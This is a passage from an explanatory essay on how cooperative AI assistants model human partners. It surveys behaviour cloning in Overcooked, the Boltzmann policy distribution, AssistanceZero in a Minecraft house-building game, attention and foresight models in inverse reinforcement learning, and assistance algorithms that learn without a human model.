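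To give programs a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained neural networks to predict a player's next action from the state of the game, a method called behaviour cloning. They used half of the recordings to build a human model for programs to practise with, and the other half to build a separate simulated human for testing them. The self-play programs scored very well when paired with themselves, but struggled to match a program that copied people when paired with the simulated human. The program that had practised with the human model did much better with the simulated human.

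The same pattern appeared with real players, but it was weaker. The program that had practised with the human model scored higher in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some. The human model predicted these players much less accurately than it predicted the simulated human, so even a fairly poor model was useful. A planning program, by contrast, did well when it had the exact model of its partner but could get stuck and do much worse with a slightly wrong one.

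None of these programs used the Boltzmann rule to model people, so the experiment shows the harm in expecting a near-perfect partner with familiar habits, but not whether adding random noise would have helped. Training with a human model also left weaknesses. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people play with the 2019 programs in the simplest kitchen and leave plates on several counters, all the programs can get stuck, including the one that used human data. They stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion.

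Newer programs trained without any human data play better with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained one program with many different simulated partners in many randomly generated kitchens. When 73 people played with it and five other programs, it earned the highest average score, and players found it more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the other programs had learned from recordings of people, so the study didn't test whether such recordings help. This kind of training also produces no explicit human model that could be inverted to infer what a person wants from their actions.

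Researchers who use Overcooked usually assume that the person's goal is a high score, so the program has no goal to infer. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. A program trained only with partners who make onion soup spoils this player's plan.

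### Habits and the Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the Boltzmann rule itself on the recorded Overcooked games. They argue that its main fault is treating each mistake as independent of the last. Someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. But if the machine already has the reward function, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicts the same for Tuesday as it did for Monday, because it treats Monday's route as a one-off mistake.

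Their alternative applies the exponential rule once, to the person's whole policy:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π)).

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π, with later rewards discounted. The person in effect draws a policy at the start and keeps it, so a machine can use each action to learn about the policy and predict the next action.

Suppose route B is better, but the person takes route A every day. For simplicity, suppose there are only two policies, one that takes A on 90 percent of days and one that takes B on 90 percent of days. The policy that favors B is worth 2 units more in total. At β = 1, the rule initially gives the policy that favors A a probability of 0.12. Each day on route A multiplies that policy's odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of an ordinary Boltzmann model that starts from the same figure.

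| Predicted chance of route A | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Boltzmann model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | 20% | 54% | 83% | 90% |

The full model covers every possible policy, which is far too many to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a network that takes the game state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list gives a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. A second network then learns from 50,000 simulated games to predict the next action from earlier ones.

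Whether the model treats people as consistent depends partly on its starting distribution, which weights policies before the exponential adjusts those weights for reward. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a starting distribution that favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. With a more even distribution, earlier actions are less informative about later ones, and the model predicted the recorded players less well.

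In the three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as behaviour cloning, although it was not trained on any human games beforehand and could adapt only during a single game of about three minutes. In several cases, a player made the same inefficient move each time a situation recurred. The policy distribution learned to predict this move, while the ordinary model kept predicting the efficient one.

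People did nothing in most time steps, so a model can score well just by predicting inaction. Even a model with no information about the reward seemed to do well for this reason. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these steps out, the ordinary model predicted better, which makes its failure less dramatic, though it still did worse than the other two.

The second detail is that Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 without fitting it to the players, because lower values produced simulated cooks who scored almost nothing. The best-fitting β would have predicted the players at least as well as random guessing, since β = 0 is random guessing. But a β low enough to explain all the pauses and detours as noise might describe a cook who hardly ever delivers a soup, while the real players delivered many.

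Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to cook with each human model, then tested them with a simulated human based on behaviour cloning, not with real people. Programs trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model tended to do poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens, and came close to those trained with a behaviour-cloned human model. It made little difference whether a program could remember its partner's earlier actions, although adapting to a partner was the reason for introducing the policy distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that programs with memory were harder to train.

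They conclude that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour. That is too strong, since Skalse and Abate's theorem allows for bad predictions as long as the best actions remain the most likely. But the repeated inefficient moves break that condition.

### Building a house the assistant cannot see

*AssistanceZero* tests human models in an assistance game where a person builds a house out of blocks in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which appears as a transparent overlay. The site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell can hold one of ten block types, including air. A correct block earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games typically had about ten possible goals.

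With a fixed human model, this is an assistance POMDP, but it is far too large to solve exactly. The researchers extended AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network also predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's action. The network learns to guess the plan from simulated building sessions in which the training program has access to the plan. The human model's role is to generate these sessions, so the assistant never has to apply Bayes' rule to a formula.

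With one simulated person, the new assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7 percent. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build very little.

The researchers then compared eight human models. Two were trained from the reward function alone, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus a bonus for unpredictable actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were trained by behaviour cloning on 18 sessions by five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with a human helper in the other half. The last three used piKL to add planning to each of the cloned models.

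The table shows four of the eight. Cross entropy is the average negative log probability that a model gave to the actions people took, so lower is better. These figures are for people building alone.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with bonus (roughly Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
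| Best cloned model | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, using that cloned model | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the cloned model gave people's actions a geometric average probability of 15 percent. The PPO model gave them about 1 in 200,000. The game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so a model that gave them all equal probability, including the many that are impossible at any given moment, would have scored about 10. The PPO model did worse than that because it gave high probability to actions that people didn't take.

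This is strong evidence against that model, but weaker evidence against the Boltzmann rule. PPO with a bonus only approximates the rule, and the bonus had a weight of 0.03. In an exact version, that weight would correspond to a β of 1/0.03, or about 33, and a person with that β would almost never place a wrong block if a right one was available. The paper compares several settings for the cloned and piKL models but does not compare different values of this weight. Both failures in the table, the very poor predictions and the superhuman speed, are what one would expect from too high a β. A model with a lower β would have predicted better, but nobody has measured by how much.

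The cloned models, by contrast, predict single actions well but build too slowly, because small errors accumulate and lead the simulated builder into situations that the five people never encountered.

PiKL corrects this by searching for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the cloned model would do. One way to write this trade-off leads back to the exponential rule:

P(a) is proportional to P_clone(a) × exp(β Q(a)),

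where Q(a) is the value of the action. (PiKL's search uses a slightly different formula, but the effect is similar.) Suppose the cloned model expects a person to pause 60 percent of the time, place the right block 30 percent and place a wrong one 10 percent, with values of 0, 1 and −1. At β = 1, the combined model gives 41, 56 and 3 percent. The builder gets faster and more accurate but still pauses a good deal, as people do. So the best human model in this study kept a preference for higher reward and dropped the assumption that actions of equal value are equally likely.

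PiKL has a setting that controls how closely it follows the cloned model. The researchers chose the value at which PiKL built about as fast as people, so the close match in the table is partly due to tuning. PiKL predicted slightly better when set to follow the cloned model more closely, but it built only 21 percent of the house in three minutes.

Predicting people is useful here only if it leads to better assistants, so the researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. However, six of the eight models are based on the same five players, which favours assistants trained with models of those players. The researchers used the piKL model built from all 18 sessions for the rest of their experiments.

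Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with a human expert, and with a baseline assistant. The baseline was a network trained to predict building and then to copy the human helper, much as companies train language models on example answers before using human preferences. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, people gave the new assistant 3.1, the baseline 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that the new assistant removed similar blocks after they broke one or two misplaced ones.

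This is good evidence that assistance games can produce a useful assistant for real people. It doesn't show how much the human model contributed, since no participant worked with an assistant that had trained on the Boltzmann-like builder.

### The price of imitation

Small amounts of data were enough for imitation in these experiments: 18 sessions in Minecraft and 16 games per kitchen in Overcooked. But Carroll and colleagues had to record people in each kitchen, whereas a researcher can apply the Boltzmann rule to a new kitchen just by writing down the reward function.

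A more serious limitation is that the recordings have to include the goal. In the Minecraft study, the researchers assigned each house, so the cloned model could learn what people do when they want that house. An assistant can then use the model to infer the goal from a person's actions. When someone reorganises their kitchen at home, nothing in the recording specifies the arrangement they want, so a network trained on such recordings will learn what they tend to do without learning what they are trying to achieve.

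One assistant in the Minecraft study gave little help this way. It learned from 10,000 simulated sessions with the plans removed, and placed a block only when it was confident that the person was about to. It built 2 percent of the house and saved the simulated person about 5 actions out of 245. An assistant of this kind would also repeat a person's mistakes. Including mistakes in a human model is useful because it helps an assistant recognise a person's goal even when the person makes a mistake. It is harmful when the assistant copies the modelled behaviour in its own actions.

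### Attention and foresight

A third approach keeps an explicit reward and replaces the noise with a theory of how people think. Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated drivers overlook ice and traffic cones, apply the exponential rule to what a driver pays attention to. The probability of attending to a set of objects C is proportional to

exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias for or against them).

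The driver then acts optimally, as if the other objects did not exist. If noticing an ice patch would improve the plan by 5 units and attending to it subtracts 1, an unbiased driver notices it 98 percent of the time. With a bias of −10 against ice, the driver notices it only 0.2 percent of the time, and so almost always drives straight over it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain such a driver by inferring an unusual reward. They fitted β, a rate of random actions, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice. The true driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A wrong reward and extra noise together could not reproduce a failure to notice something. But their own method assumes that the driver's reward is known,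 so it has not yet inferred both what a real person wants and what they overlook.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from two simulators, one with 52 people crossing a road on foot and the other with 47 people overtaking on a highway. The method builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It infers one reward function shared by several planners, which add up rewards over different numbers of future steps. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each situation, since a person may look only a step or two ahead when a car is close. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what people did in new episodes.

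| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the road-crossing task, most of the improvement comes from limiting foresight, while on the highway most of it comes from letting foresight vary. Cloning still predicts best, though on the highway a rule of thumb based on the time left before a collision did equally well, so predicting these drivers did not require inferring a reward.

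For an assistant, the inferred reward matters more than the prediction. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Changing the human model improved the predictions considerably but changed the inferred reward much less. Nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so the study can't show which estimate is more accurate, and an assistant might have served them about equally well with either.

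### Learning without a human model

The algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 don't use a Boltzmann-rational model of the human. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward. The assistant keeps a separate record for each action the person can take and learns which responses to that action have recently led to high rewards. If bringing tea after the person presses the red button keeps leading to a high reward, the assistant learns to bring tea without modeling why the person pressed red.

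But the person has to follow a prescribed algorithm. It computes a good policy for each player from past preferences, and the person carries out the human's policy, changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. If both players follow their algorithms, their total reward is at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

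These guarantees do not cover a person who makes random or systematic mistakes. They also require the person's preferences to be independent of what the assistant does, which would exclude someone who develops a taste for tea because the assistant keeps bringing it. The assistant also sees the reward after every round. The robots in the off-switch game and inverse reward design never see it, which is why they need a human model.
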